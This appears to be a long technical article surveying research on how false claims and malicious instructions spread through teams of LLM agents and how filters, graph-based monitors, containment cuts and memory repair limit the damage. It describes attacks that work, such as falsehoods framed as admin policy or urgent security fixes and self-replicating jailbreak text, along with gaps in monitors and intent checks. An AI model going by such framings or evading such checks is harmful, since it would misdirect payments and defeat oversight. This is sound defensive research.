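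In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues acted as an outsider and inserted a single false message into tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. A plainly worded claim rarely affected the final result, although it did so in 46.7% of the mathematics runs with one framework, MetaGPT. In five frameworks, the same kind of claim corrupted 85% to 100% of final results when they presented it as company policy or as verified by an administrator, and 77% to 100% when they presented it as an urgent security fix. The sixth framework, CrewAI, did better, with 32% to 52% of results corrupted.

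Wording alone therefore raised the success rate from near zero to nearly 100%. An operator who estimates *q* from ordinary mistakes could conclude that errors die out, and badly underestimate how far an attack would spread.

How far a falsehood spread also depended on where it began. In both LangGraph and CrewAI, a falsehood that began with the coordinator affected all the agents, while one that began with a worker affected 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Workers in these teams communicate through the coordinator, so a worker's error reaches the others only if the coordinator accepts it. In the invoice example, B stands between D and C in the same way, and whether B checks the translation matters more than how many invoices D may open.

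### Filtering messages one claim at a time

Xie and colleagues propose a filter that intercepts each message before another agent reads it. The filter splits the message into claims and compares each with a store of claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the store goes through. If a claim contradicts the store, the filter returns it to the sender for a rewrite, along with the conflicting evidence.

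Many claims are new, and the filter has three modes for handling them. The fast mode forwards them with a warning. The balanced mode uses a knowledge base and a language model to check only those from influential agents, such as coordinators and summarisers. The strict mode checks every new claim.

In three frameworks, the filter was compared with three other defences. One had each agent review its own message, another (AGrail) evaluated whole messages, and the third restricted which agent could act next.

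| Defence | Results free of the falsehood | Results free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Restricted order of agents | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

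AGrail and the restricted order kept most results clean largely by stopping the team from finishing. The filter doesn't stop the team because it can remove one claim and let the rest of the message through.

Its averages include the plainly worded attack, which seldom works anyway. Without that attack, the fast mode kept about 86% of results clean and the strict mode about 93%. In LangGraph, however, the fast mode kept only 58.3% of results clean when the falsehood looked like company policy, and none of the three modes kept more than 76.7% clean against the false security fix.

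The filter has to block claims to be useful. When it checked claims but didn't block or rewrite them, 3.1% of results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

In terms of the simple model, the filter reduces *q*. In LangGraph, the fitted adoption rate fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in fast mode, and the final share of affected agents fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ was zero, so β × ρ still exceeded δ. By the researchers' condition, the falsehood would keep spreading in a longer run, but more slowly.

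D's translation would be a hard case for this filter. The false account number is a new claim, so the store contains nothing to contradict it. The fast mode would attach a warning and forward it, and the safety of the $5,000 would then depend on whether B and C heeded the warning. The strict mode needs an independent source, which here is the original invoice. Ordinary software can compare the digits of an amount or account number with the original without interpreting the surrounding text.

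### Does the structure of the team help?

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six multi-agent systems of two to five agents. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and replaced a fifth of the lines with wrong ones. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models.

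Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where the agents talk to one another as equals, and by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, so the ranking is more dependable than the exact figures. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming tasks, which suffered most from faults, and this may exaggerate the difference.

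Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a senior agent that sees several versions of the same answer, such as a judge who listens to two debaters. The invoice team has a coordinator at the top, but only D translates the invoices, so nobody has a second version to compare, and the team behaves like a linear one for this kind of error. It would come closer to what Huang and colleagues tested if two translators worked on the same invoice and the payment stopped when they disagreed, provided that hidden text in the invoice could not mislead both.

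Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 9.9% in mathematics, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation. The low figure for translation shouldn't reassure the finance manager, because the researchers scored translations with BLEURT, which automatically measures how close a translation is to a reference version. A translation with one wrong digit in a bank account number could score almost as well as a perfect one.

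Obvious errors sometimes led to improvements. In one example, another agent noticed a mistake the researchers had planted and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older mistake that nobody had mentioned. Subtle errors were harder to stop. In another example, a system found a bug in a program but accepted the same bug when the code included a false comment that someone had fixed it.

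Huang and colleagues limited the damage by telling every agent to challenge the messages it received and by adding an inspector that read and corrected every message. In a linear team of programming agents, faulty instructions to an agent had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The two additions together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. This was the best result, and the inspector was always honest. An inspector is also an agent that reads everything, so an attacker who could persuade it would gain the reach of a coordinator.

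A much larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to show that structure matters even more. It compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving each structure the same tools and computing budget. It reports that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator.

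Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the text the agents generated while working, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not as ratios of wrong answers. When they compared failed tasks instead, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, independent agents 37.0% and agents under a coordinator 46.3%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, while coordinated agents failed about as often as a single agent. The 17.2 figure cannot measure errors spreading from agent to agent, because the independent agents never read one another's work.

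*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the same figures alongside a theorem that helps show why they should be interpreted carefully. Suppose *n* agents do separate subtasks, each fails with probability *p*, and a single failure spoils the combined result. The combined result then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most *np*, so the amplification is at most *n*. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d). Kim and colleagues' main comparison used teams of at most four agents, so under the theorem's assumptions a true ratio of failure probabilities could not have reached 17.2.

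Their breakdown by type of error is more useful for the invoice example. Between 15.8% and 25.2% of single-agent runs left out relevant context, and a coordinator cut this to 8.3%. Numerical errors fell less, from 20.9% to 24.1% of single-agent runs to 18.3% with a coordinator. In teams that combined a coordinator with direct conversation between workers, they rose to 26.4% as rounding mistakes passed from one agent to another. A general instruction to check each other's work may therefore be least effective against numerical errors, which matter most in payments.

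### Text that makes agents pass it on

A false account number spreads only if other agents happen to need it, but malicious instructions can also tell the agents that read them to pass them on. Huang and colleagues cite two demonstrations from 2024. *Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues, showed that malicious behaviour could spread from a single image through agents' conversations and stored memories. Yu and colleagues used one message from one agent to make every agent in a group ignore its safety training.

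Text of this kind can raise both parts of R. It is written to be obeyed, which raises *q*, and it can include an instruction for the agent to forward it to all its contacts, which raises *k*. In the invoice example, a hidden instruction could make B send the false account to agents that had no reason to read the translation.

Developers have replaced the models in those demonstrations, so the 2024 results don't show how easily the same text would spread today. Later work suggests that agents can pass on attacks that would fail if an outsider tried them directly. For *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected malicious tool instructions that had failed against GPT-4o-mini, then built teams in which some agents acted as attackers. In a chain of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time at the start and 36.5% after three rounds of conversation.

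An error can also spread without being copied exactly. Xie and colleagues count an agent as affected if its conclusion depends on the falsehood, even if the agent never repeats the wording. A scanner that looks for the same text in many messages would miss a claim that each agent rephrased.

### Finding suspect agents from their conversations

An operator can also look for agents that behave suspiciously and cut them off from the others, instead of checking each claim. G-Safeguard, built by Wang and colleagues, does this after every round of conversation. It represents the team as a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each line of communication. A language-processing model converts what each agent has said, and what it has sent along each arrow, into lists of numbers that represent the meaning. A graph neural network then combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours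 to estimate the probability that the agent is under attack. For the next round, G-Safeguard removes all outgoing arrows from any agent it classifies as risky, so that agent can still receive messages but can't send them.

The researchers train the network on examples in which they know who the attackers are. For the prompt attacks, they generated 800 conversations in teams with different numbers of connections. The network can also work on teams of other sizes because it learns general patterns of influence rather than the layout of one team.

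In the GPT-4o-mini chain, G-Safeguard held the tool attacks' success rate to 3.0% after three rounds, compared with 36.5% without it. On common-sense questions in the same chain, attackers' success rate started at 29.1% and went to 45.9% without G-Safeguard and 27.5% with it. G-Safeguard therefore stopped the spread but undid little of the initial damage. It helped less in a chain running on Llama 3.1 70B, where tool attacks succeeded half the time at the start. Their success rate rose to 69.6% without G-Safeguard and 60.8% with it.

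G-Safeguard depends on labelled attacks, and a new kind of attack may not resemble them. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) is meant to avoid this problem by learning what normal conversation looks like. Its graph has a separate point for each agent at each moment, so it records how the conversation develops. The system compresses the graph into a short summary, then tries to rebuild the agents' responses and connections from it. If the rebuilt version of an agent differs greatly from the real one, the agent gets a high anomaly score. GUARDIAN removes the most anomalous agent from later rounds and continues to learn from the rest.

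Zhou and colleagues claim state-of-the-art accuracy for this method, which needs neither labelled attacks nor changes to the language models. Its weakness is that an unusual agent isn't necessarily wrong. If a falsehood has already convinced four agents out of five, the fifth, which still has the right answer, may look like the anomaly. Removing it would take away the team's best chance of correcting itself. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, nearly every agent often ended up relying on the same false claim, which suggests that such majorities can form quickly.

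Both systems have trouble detecting small factual changes. They convert each message into numbers that represent its general meaning, and two translations that differ by one digit in an account number would produce nearly the same result. D's false translation might therefore look normal.

Cutting off the wrong agent can also do harm, especially in a team with only one agent for each job. If G-Safeguard mistakenly silenced B, C would receive no summary and couldn't pay anyone. A debate among five agents, by contrast, could continue without one of them.

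Both systems also examine the conversation only after a round finishes. In a debate of several rounds, this leaves time to silence an attacker before the team settles on an answer. But D speaks only once, so by the time either system examined the conversation, B would have read the translation and C might have paid. To prevent that payment, the check has to happen before B reads the translation or before C's request reaches the bank.

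## Can the spread be cut after other agents have read the bad output?

Blocking D after B has read its translation is too late, because the false account number is already in B's work. The agents that could send money to that account are A and C, neither of which is compromised. An operator could shut down the whole team, but that would also stop payments and ledger entries unrelated to D. Zhan and colleagues' system, Airlock, looks for the work that depends on the bad output and blocks only what could lead to harm.

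Some of the harm can often still be prevented. In one test service, the alert came 15 seconds after an assistant had started working from a faulty lamp schedule. By then, 15 of 81 tasks depended on the schedule and seven wrong commands had reached the lamp, but another 13 were still to come. Across the tests, agents had requested only one of 76 preventable actions when the alert arrived. Emptying the queue of pending requests would therefore have prevented almost none of them, because the rest would come from work that had not started yet.

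### Tracing what the bad output has reached

Airlock runs a trusted program on each site, meaning each machine or group of agents that it manages separately. Agents hold no credentials for outside services. They have to send every message and action through this program, which records them in the site's log. A central coordinator combines the logs into a provenance graph, with an arrow from one piece of work to another if the agent doing the second read the first's output or continued the same conversation.

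When an alert names a faulty output, the coordinator puts it in a starting set X₀ and follows the arrows forward. A piece of work *v* is tainted under this rule:

taint(v) ⇔ v ∈ X₀, or there is an arrow u → v with taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

Here t_taint(u) is when *u* became tainted, and t_use(u → v) is when *v* used *u*'s output. The second condition makes the rule time-respecting. Suppose B sends A a summary of the domestic invoices at 9:00, reads D's false translation at 9:03, and sends C a second summary at 9:04. The graph has arrows from B to both A and C, but taint passes only to C, because A read B's summary before B became tainted.

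Airlock tends to mark too much as tainted because it assumes that an agent used everything it received unless the agent declares which inputs it used. In a trial with three commercial coding agents, an out-of-date document led to just three pieces of text, but Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted. It also kept reopening the incident while an agent was reading the tainted text to correct it.

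An alert may also name a symptom instead of the source, such as a strange payment by C. Airlock then follows the arrows backward to list possible origins. In 36 test runs, the symptom always came first on the list and the true origin second. Starting from the symptom was good enough in 27 runs. In the other nine, the original fault had also fed branches unconnected to the symptom, and harmful actions got through there. If Airlock started from C's payment, it could miss A in the same way.

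### Quarantine or a selective cut

Airlock's default response is full quarantine. It pauses all tainted agents, blocks their outgoing actions, and holds every tainted file and pending action. This needs no calculation beyond the tracing, but it also stops the tainted agents' harmless work.

The alternative is to let tainted work continue as long as it can't cause a protected effect, such as a payment. Airlock builds a second graph of only what can still happen, including running agents, undelivered messages, pending actions and the next steps that each agent's permissions allow. D's reply to B is not in this graph, because nothing can undo it. Airlock then looks for the least disruptive set of holds that leaves no path from tainted work to a protected effect.

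Suppose the alert arrives after B has read the translation but before its summary has reached anyone, so only B is tainted. C checks the ledger before it pays, so the false detail could reach the bank through C, A, or A's entries in the ledger. The weight of a link is the number of healthy tasks that would have to wait if it were blocked.

| Link | What it carries | Cost of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
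| B → A | summary for the coordinator | 6 |
| B → C | summary for the payer | 2 |
| A → ledger | new entries | 3 |
| ledger → C | entries that C checks | 1 |
| A → bank | A's own payments | 1 |
| C → bank | C's payments | 5 |

A cut divides the five nodes into two groups, one with B and one with the bank, and blocks every link from B's group to the bank's. Each of the other three nodes can go in either group, so there are eight possible cuts. Four of them best illustrate the choice of where to cut.

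| Nodes the false detail may still reach | Links to block | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| B only | B → A, B → C | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| B, A | B → C, A → ledger, A → bank | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| B, A, ledger | B → C, ledger → C, A → bank | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| B, A, ledger, C | A → bank, C → bank | 1 + 5 = 6 |

Full quarantine is the first row and has a cost of 8. The lowest-cost cut has a cost of 4. It lets A read the summary and update the ledger, and lets C keep paying bills that other agents have checked. However, A's work and the ledger may now contain the false account number, and somebody will have to correct them.

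We can confirm that 4 is the minimum without checking all eight cuts by treating each link as a pipe, with its weight as the capacity, and sending as much water as possible from B to the bank. Two units can go through C, one through A directly, and one through A, the ledger and C, for a total of four. All of that water has to cross any cut, so no cut can have a total weight below 4. The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the largest flow always equals the weight of the minimum cut, and standard algorithms find both quickly even in large graphs.

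### Switches that block several links at once

Some controls block several links at once, which can make the problem much harder. For example, revoking a credential that several agents share blocks all of their links to a service. Suppose tainted data could reach the bank by hundreds of routes, and revoking each credential would block some of them. Finding the smallest set of revocations that blocks every route is the Set Cover problem. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

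Zhan and colleagues show that any Set Cover problem can be turned into a containment problem with the same answer, so a fast method for containment would also solve Set Cover quickly. The worst case is also hard to approximate. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor below about ln *n* of the optimum for *n* routes. For 1,000 routes, that factor is about 6.9.

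Mathematicians had already studied a closely related problem, in which each link has a label and removing a label removes every link that has it. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (2019) describes two earlier proofs that this problem is NP-hard. A link can also have several labels, just as several controls might each be able to block the same action. For this version, *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (2019) finds that getting within a factor of √2 of the minimum is NP-hard even if no route has more than two links.

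Airlock usually avoids the difficulty because each agent's switches are nested, so each switch blocks a subset of what the previous one blocks. Pausing agent A blocks its messages, emails and payments. Holding A's outside actions blocks only the emails and payments, and revoking its bank permission blocks only the payments.

Nested switches can be drawn as ordinary links in a chain:

A → (pause, cost 6) → (hold outside actions, cost 2) → (revoke bank permission, cost 1) → bank

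Messages branch off after the first link, emails after the second, and payments after the third. Cutting the second link stops emails and payments but not messages, just as the real switch would. Zhan and colleagues prove that if the switches at every node are nested or affect separate links, one max-flow calculation on the enlarged graph gives the exact answer. The calculation took about 0.03 milliseconds in their tests.

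The chain doesn't work for credentials that overlap only partly. If one blocks routes 1 and 2 and another blocks routes 2 and 3, neither can come first. Airlock checks for such cases and, if they involve 12 or fewer switches, tries every combination of those switches, which can take 4,096 max-flow calculations. Beyond 12, it uses a general optimisation program, which is exact but not guaranteed to be fast. The quick method still works if each agent has its own credential.

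### Holds that arrive too late

A cheap cut is useless if the money leaves before the hold takes effect. Airlock therefore counts a hold as blocking a link only if

t_now + β + L < d

where β is an allowance for planning, L is the expected time for the hold to take effect at its site, and *d* is the earliest time at which the link could be used. The tests used 50 milliseconds for β and 400 for L. If C's payment will leave in two seconds, a hold counts. If it will leave in 300 milliseconds, the hold doesn't count, and Airlock has to look for another way to stop the payment.

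These are only estimates. At the busiest site, 1% of confirmations took about 2.3 seconds or longer. Zhan and colleagues tested the deadlines by delaying the commands by one second and by four seconds. The version with deadlines let no harmful action through after the alert, but the version without them failed in only one of 12 runs. The reasoning behind the deadlines is simple, but the evidence for them is thin.

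### Hold first, then release

The agents keep working while Airlock calculates a cut. Each site also has its own log, and entries from different sites can't be reliably ordered. The coordinator may therefore choose a cut based on a situation that has already changed. Airlock handles this with a procedure called fence-then-prune.

When the alert comes, Airlock applies the first cut it finds. It also labels every agent the tainted data could still reach, so that the site holds anything new these agents send until the coordinator decides whether to let it through. If the cut might come too late for some protected effect, Airlock also holds everything leaving the tainted agents.

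The coordinator then waits for confirmation from the logs. Suppose C's site reports that a hold took effect at entry 812 of its log, but the coordinator has read only up to entry 790. One of the 22 missing entries could be a message that C sent to another agent just before the hold. The coordinator has to read all of them before it can know what is tainted.

The fence is complete at τ₁, the first moment when four conditions hold together:

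1. Every site has confirmed its holds, and the coordinator has read each site's log up to the confirmation.
2. Every agent that tainted data could still reach has a label.
3. The coordinator has worked out from those logs what is tainted, treating doubtful cases as tainted.
4. The confirmed holds leave no path from tainted work to any protected effect on the list.

After τ₁, Airlock recalculates the minimum cut from the updated graph and releases the temporary holds it no longer needs. Before each release, it checks that the remaining holds still block every path. In the invoice example, it might first stop everything B sends, then let the summary go to A a fraction of a second later.

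### What Theorem 5 guarantees

Let X(τ) be the tainted work at time τ, G(τ) the graph of what can still happen, and H(τ) the holds in force. Theorem 5 states that for every τ ≥ τ₁, no path leads from X(τ) to a protected effect in G(τ) once we remove the links that H(τ) blocks. No tainted protected effect can therefore occur at or after τ₁, including while Airlock is releasing holds. The theorem has six hypotheses:

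- Every message and outside action passes through Airlock's software.
- The starting set X₀ contains the true source of the fault.
- Sites check for holds at the last moment before an action takes effect, and report where in the log each hold began.
- Sites hold new events from labelled agents, and the labels always cover everything that tainted data could reach.
- Airlock releases a hold only if the others still form a complete cut.
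- The coordinator does not miss taint because logs from different sites arrive in the wrong order.

The proof covers every event that can happen after τ₁. If a tainted agent's message reaches another agent, the cut already allowed for the recipient to become tainted, and the holds beyond it remain in place. If an agent tries something new, either it is labelled and the site holds the action, or it is unlabelled and no tainted data can have reached it. New holds only remove paths, and Airlock checks every release first. None of these events can open a path to a protected effect, so if no path exists at τ₁, none will exist later.

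This argument depends on the labels. When Zhan and colleagues removed most of them in a simplified model of the protocol, harmful actions got through after τ₁ in 31 of 400 runs, compared with none under the full conditions.

The guarantee begins only at τ₁, so it doesn't cover payments made before then, even if they come after the alert. In the main tests, τ₁ came a median of 0.18 seconds after the alert, and within 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs. But the theorem sets no limit on this delay. If one site loses its connection, τ₁ may never come. Airlock then keeps its holds and reports the result as indeterminate.

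### Comparison with the controls in A2A and LangGraph

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls built into LangGraph and Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents. Teams of seven agents followed fixed plans, and the researchers planted a fault such as a wrong value or an outdated file. In some runs, which they call rogue, the tainted agents also took actions outside the plan and started new tasks.

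They counted a run as clean if no tainted protected effect occurred between the alert and the end of the run. This is stricter than the theorem because it includes the time before τ₁. They also measured how much of the healthy work at risk of disruption the team finished without redoing it.

| Control | Clean runs, planted fault | Clean runs, rogue agents | Work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 94% |
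| A2A, block its output | 0 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| LangGraph, block and resume | 6 of 18 | 3 of 6 | – |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 83% |
| Airlock, cheapest cut | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent failed because other agents had already read its output, and those agents took every harmful action. For LangGraph's block-and-resume control, the only reported result is a comparison on matched runs, in which Airlock's cut kept 68 percentage points more work.

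Returning to a checkpoint was clean, and the teams usually finished all their healthy tasks eventually. But they reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions that affected the outside world. If those actions had been payments, some suppliers would have been paid twice.

The software gave each control an accurate alert that named the source of the fault, so these results measure containment, not detection. Airlock's detectors look for agents that exceed their permissions or resource limits, and they caught 35 of 36 such faults. D's false translation breaks no limit, so another system or a person would have to detect it.

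### When is the cut better than quarantine?

On 36 matched runs, the average difference in work kept was only 2.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, although the medians of 83% and 100% make the cut look clearly better. In a larger comparison on Airlock's own software, with 54 runs for each method, both methods were clean every time, and the cut's average advantage in work kept was again too small to distinguish from chance.

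In the same comparison, silencing the flagged agent, as G-Safeguard does, left only 12 of the 54 runs clean. Stopping every task that could depend on the faulty agent left all 54 clean but kept a median of 38% of the work. A greedy method that repeatedly picks the hold with the most benefit relative to its disruption did as well as the exact minimum cut, because each tainted branch usually had only one or two places to cut. For small teams, then, most of the benefit comes from tracing who read what, rather than from calculating the exact minimum cut.

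The cut did much better when the fault spread densely. In ten runs of one workflow, tainted agents took as many extra actions and started as many new tasks as the test allowed. The cut kept 100% of the healthy work in every run, while full quarantine kept 54%. That result may not extend to other workflows. In 1,860 pairs of simulated runs with spreading faults, the cut was clean 0.91 percentage points more often but kept 0.76 points less work.

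### Tests in a smart home

The tests with real language models took place in a building with three meeting rooms and a lobby. Agents read a shared calendar, set the lamps and posted announcements, while an assistant answered questions about the day's schedule. Zhan and colleagues ran the system 161 times with six sets of models: two open models on local machines, three commercial models and one mixture. In the runs with a fault, they altered one calendar booking.

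The model that read the false booking accepted it in every run. Without containment, the runs on Qwen, one of the open models, produced 60 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert, and 20 runs on other models produced 75. With either form of Airlock, there were none after the alert. Home Assistant, which controlled the lamps, separately recorded 1,870 changes of lamp state, and all of them matched an action that Airlock had let through.

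When the false booking reached the main planning agent, full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering any of its six questions. The cut blocked only lamp commands and announcements, so the assistant answered five questions correctly and got only the one about the altered booking wrong.

Letting a tainted agent talk can turn out much worse. In the service with the faulty lamp schedule, the assistant kept the schedule in its memory and used it in every later reply. When the alert came late, the cut protected the lamp but let through an average of 33 answers per run that depended on the false schedule, while full quarantine let none through. Neither gave any correct answers out of 45. Whoever sets up the system has to decide whether wrong answers count as a protected effect, and they should count if the finance manager acts on what A reports.

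### When the logs fall behind

Airlock has so far worked well only for small teams. Zhan and colleagues also ran a workflow with 63 agents, divided among 16, 32 or 63 sites. The coordinator could not read the logs fast enough, and at 63 sites it was typically 52 to 91 seconds behind. None of the 22 runs reached τ₁, and only one, at 16 sites, was clean after the alert.

Airlock never wrongly reported that it had contained the fault, and never released a hold too early. But it can't stop an action before it receives the log entry that connects the action with the fault. Log entries arrive immediately in the simulations, so they predicted that every run at 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten runs in the real test was clean. This is a reason for caution about the 24,266 simulated runs that make up most of the evaluation.

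Overload could also be a weapon. An attacker might deliberately fill the logs to delay τ₁, which Airlock's threat model doesn't cover.

### Repairing what the agents remember

Containment blocks future actions but leaves the false account number in B's memory and in the ledger. If the operator removes the holds without cleaning up both, the same bad payment can happen again. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a clean-up method that starts once someone has identified the faulty memories.

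Their method also builds a dependency graph and follows it forward. It keeps any conclusion supported by at least one source that the fault did not touch. It deletes the faulty memories, marks the unsupported steps as invalid, and reruns only the steps that the final answer needs.

The method produced correct answers on 85.3% of 150 shopping, travel and customer support tasks. The best alternative, in which a language model decided what to repair, got 77.3% right and needed more model calls. But when the researchers asked the last question again using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the method's corrected answers were wrong again, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Rerunning almost every step lowered that rate to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per task instead of 5.7. These results all come from single runs on GPT-4o, an old model.

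The test for independent support may leave some errors in place because one untouched source is enough to keep a conclusion, even if that source supports only part of it. If B recorded its summary as a single conclusion based on 36 good invoices and D's false translation, the good invoices would be enough to keep the whole summary, including the false account number. In the 150 tasks, 141 of the 143 memories derived from affected work passed the test, so the repair mainly deleted the faulty memories that someone had already identified.

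*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes the stricter approach of withdrawing everything that depended on the bad record before repairing any of it. Each repair then has a value and a cost, and may require other repairs first. For example, if a corrected summary has a net value of 5 but first needs a corrected translation with a net value of −2, the system should repair both, for a net gain of 3. Choosing the best set of repairs is another minimum cut problem, which one calculation solves exactly.

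In the MemoRepair experiments, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the record of dependencies is complete. It recovered more than 91% of what a full repair would have recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But it restored only 5% to 45% of the items it tried to restore, depending on the type of change, and even a full repair would have restored less than half. A team that relies on its memory could therefore lose a lot of it.

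### Delaying actions that nobody can undo

Neither kind of repair can recall an email or a bank transfer. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that avoids the need to by holding irreversible actions until the whole group of related steps has succeeded. The software carries out reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, at once and cancels them if a later step fails.

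In one experiment, the researchers made 500 workflows fail after an agent had asked to send an email. Atomix sent none of those emails. A system that tried to compensate for finished actions afterwards sent 400, and one that returned to a checkpoint and retried sent 200. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails from workflows that succeeded. These results depend on classifying actions correctly. When the researchers labelled email as reversible, 300 of the 500 emails from failed workflows went out.

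Atomix doesn't check whether an action's content is correct. If D's false translation causes no error, the workflow succeeds and Atomix releases the payment. The operator can add a safeguard just before the release, such as comparing the account number with the original invoice.

Holding payments for a fixed time would also make Airlock more useful. With a 30-minute hold, a payment that C requested at 9:05 would still be waiting if the alert came at 9:20, and Airlock could block it. The hold would give the operator 30 minutes to notice the fault, but every supplier would be paid half an hour later.

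## What do the proofs assume, and what happens when an assumption fails?

Holding payments for 30 minutes helps only if every payment goes through the software that holds them. If C had a second route to the bank, the false payment could leave at once, even if the software worked correctly. Every containment bound depends on assumptions like this. Its strength also depends on the kind of argument that supports it, because researchers use the word "proof" for arguments that establish quite different things.

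### From deduction to experiment

The subset rule and the theorem that reach never grows along a chain are both deduced from definitions. This is the strongest kind of support, and no experiment could overturn either result. Muruaga claims the theorem holds for any software that follows the model faithfully, but the proof doesn't show whether a particular program does.

Patil describes most of SentinelAgent's properties as guarantees by construction. For example, a new token's scope never exceeds its parent's because the token service won't sign a wider one. This guarantee depends on the service's code being correct, which Patil compares to a programming language's safety depending on a correct compiler. A mistake in the scope comparison, within the prototype's roughly 350 lines of code, can let agents gain permissions even if the proof is valid. Patil tested for such mistakes with 29 unusual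 cases, including replayed requests, revoked tokens and a chain of depth 32, and the service handled them all correctly.

A model checker looks for mistakes in a system's design instead of its code. Patil wrote a simplified description of the service in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. The model checker TLC then computed every state the design could reach and tested six of the seven properties in each. It found no violations in either of two configurations, which had 368,509 and 2,744,789 states.

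That check is conclusive for those two configurations, but not for larger ones. If an error needs five agents to occur, a model with four will never show it. The number of states shouldn't be read as a sample size, since many states may differ only in small details such as the order of two events. TLC checked the TLA+ description, not the Python code, so a mistake in the code could still break a property.

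Patil also states four "meta-theorems" about the seven properties as a group and supports them largely by listing cases. One is that no property is redundant. For each property, Patil constructed an attack that succeeded when that property was missing and failed when all seven were in place.

Two others concern an attacker who evades some of the properties. Patil modeled an agent with 11 possible actions and calculated what the attacker could do for each of the 126 ways to evade at least one, but not all, of the seven properties. Evading a single property gave the attacker at most one of the 11 actions. Patil concludes that the attacker remains bounded unless all seven fail.

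The proof by cases is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Counting actions treats a $50,000 payment the same as reading a public web page. "Bounded" here means only that at least one property still holds, which is true by definition if the attacker has evaded six or fewer. If the only remaining property is the ability to reconstruct the chain, an auditor can later find out who authorised a theft, but nothing prevents the theft.

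Patil also combines evasions incorrectly. The paper describes the attacker's options under a combination of evasions as the intersection of the options under each one. Suppose evading the check on calls lets an attacker send data to an outside address, and evading the check on outputs lets the attacker return a forbidden profile. An attacker who evades both checks can do both things, but the intersection is empty, which would mean that the attacker loses options by defeating more checks. The correct set must include the union of the options, along with any attacks that work only when both checks fail.

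Experiments are often the only evidence about how language models behave, though they can't prove a bound. SentinelAgent's remaining property requires every subtask to preserve the user's original intent, and a small language model checks this by comparing the two. The model caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks without special training and 88.3% after training on 190 examples. In a separate test, however, the intent check missed 20 of 23 carefully reworded attacks.

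Patil argues that no fixed procedure could judge intent without error. For example, the instruction "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" might describe community support or a sale of data to insurers. Patil also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide every question about what programs do, but acknowledges that it applies only by analogy. The paper's eight ambiguous examples make the difficulty plausible but don't prove that it is unavoidable.

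The complete system scored perfectly on Patil's benchmark, and the paper gives a 95% confidence limit of 2.5% on its miss rate. That limit would apply to future attacks only if they resembled a random sample from the benchmark.

### The assumptions behind the bounds

The table lists nine assumptions that support containment bounds. "Combination rules" are the lists of actions that must not occur together in one session.

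| Assumption | What depends on it | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker does not control the enforcement point | reach, action and taint bounds | limits that someone else enforces, such as the bank |
| Every action passes through the enforcement point | reach, action and taint bounds | a bound on only the actions that do pass through |
| The policy is correct | reach and taint bounds, combination rules | exact enforcement of the wrong limit |
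| The attacker controls only one agent | the reach bound for a single agent | the combined scopes of all the agents under the attacker's control |
| Each agent has its own credentials | reach bound, revocation of a single agent | the full scope of the shared credential, which an operator must withdraw from everyone or no one |
| Agents have no hidden channel | taint bound, combination rules | each agent's own reach bound |
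| Someone detects the failure and names its true source | action and taint bounds | scopes, expiry times and spending caps |
| The software admits simultaneous actions one at a time | combination rules, shared budgets | checks that consider each action alone |
| Records of past actions outlast the session | combination rules and budgets that cover several sessions | a separate limit for each session |

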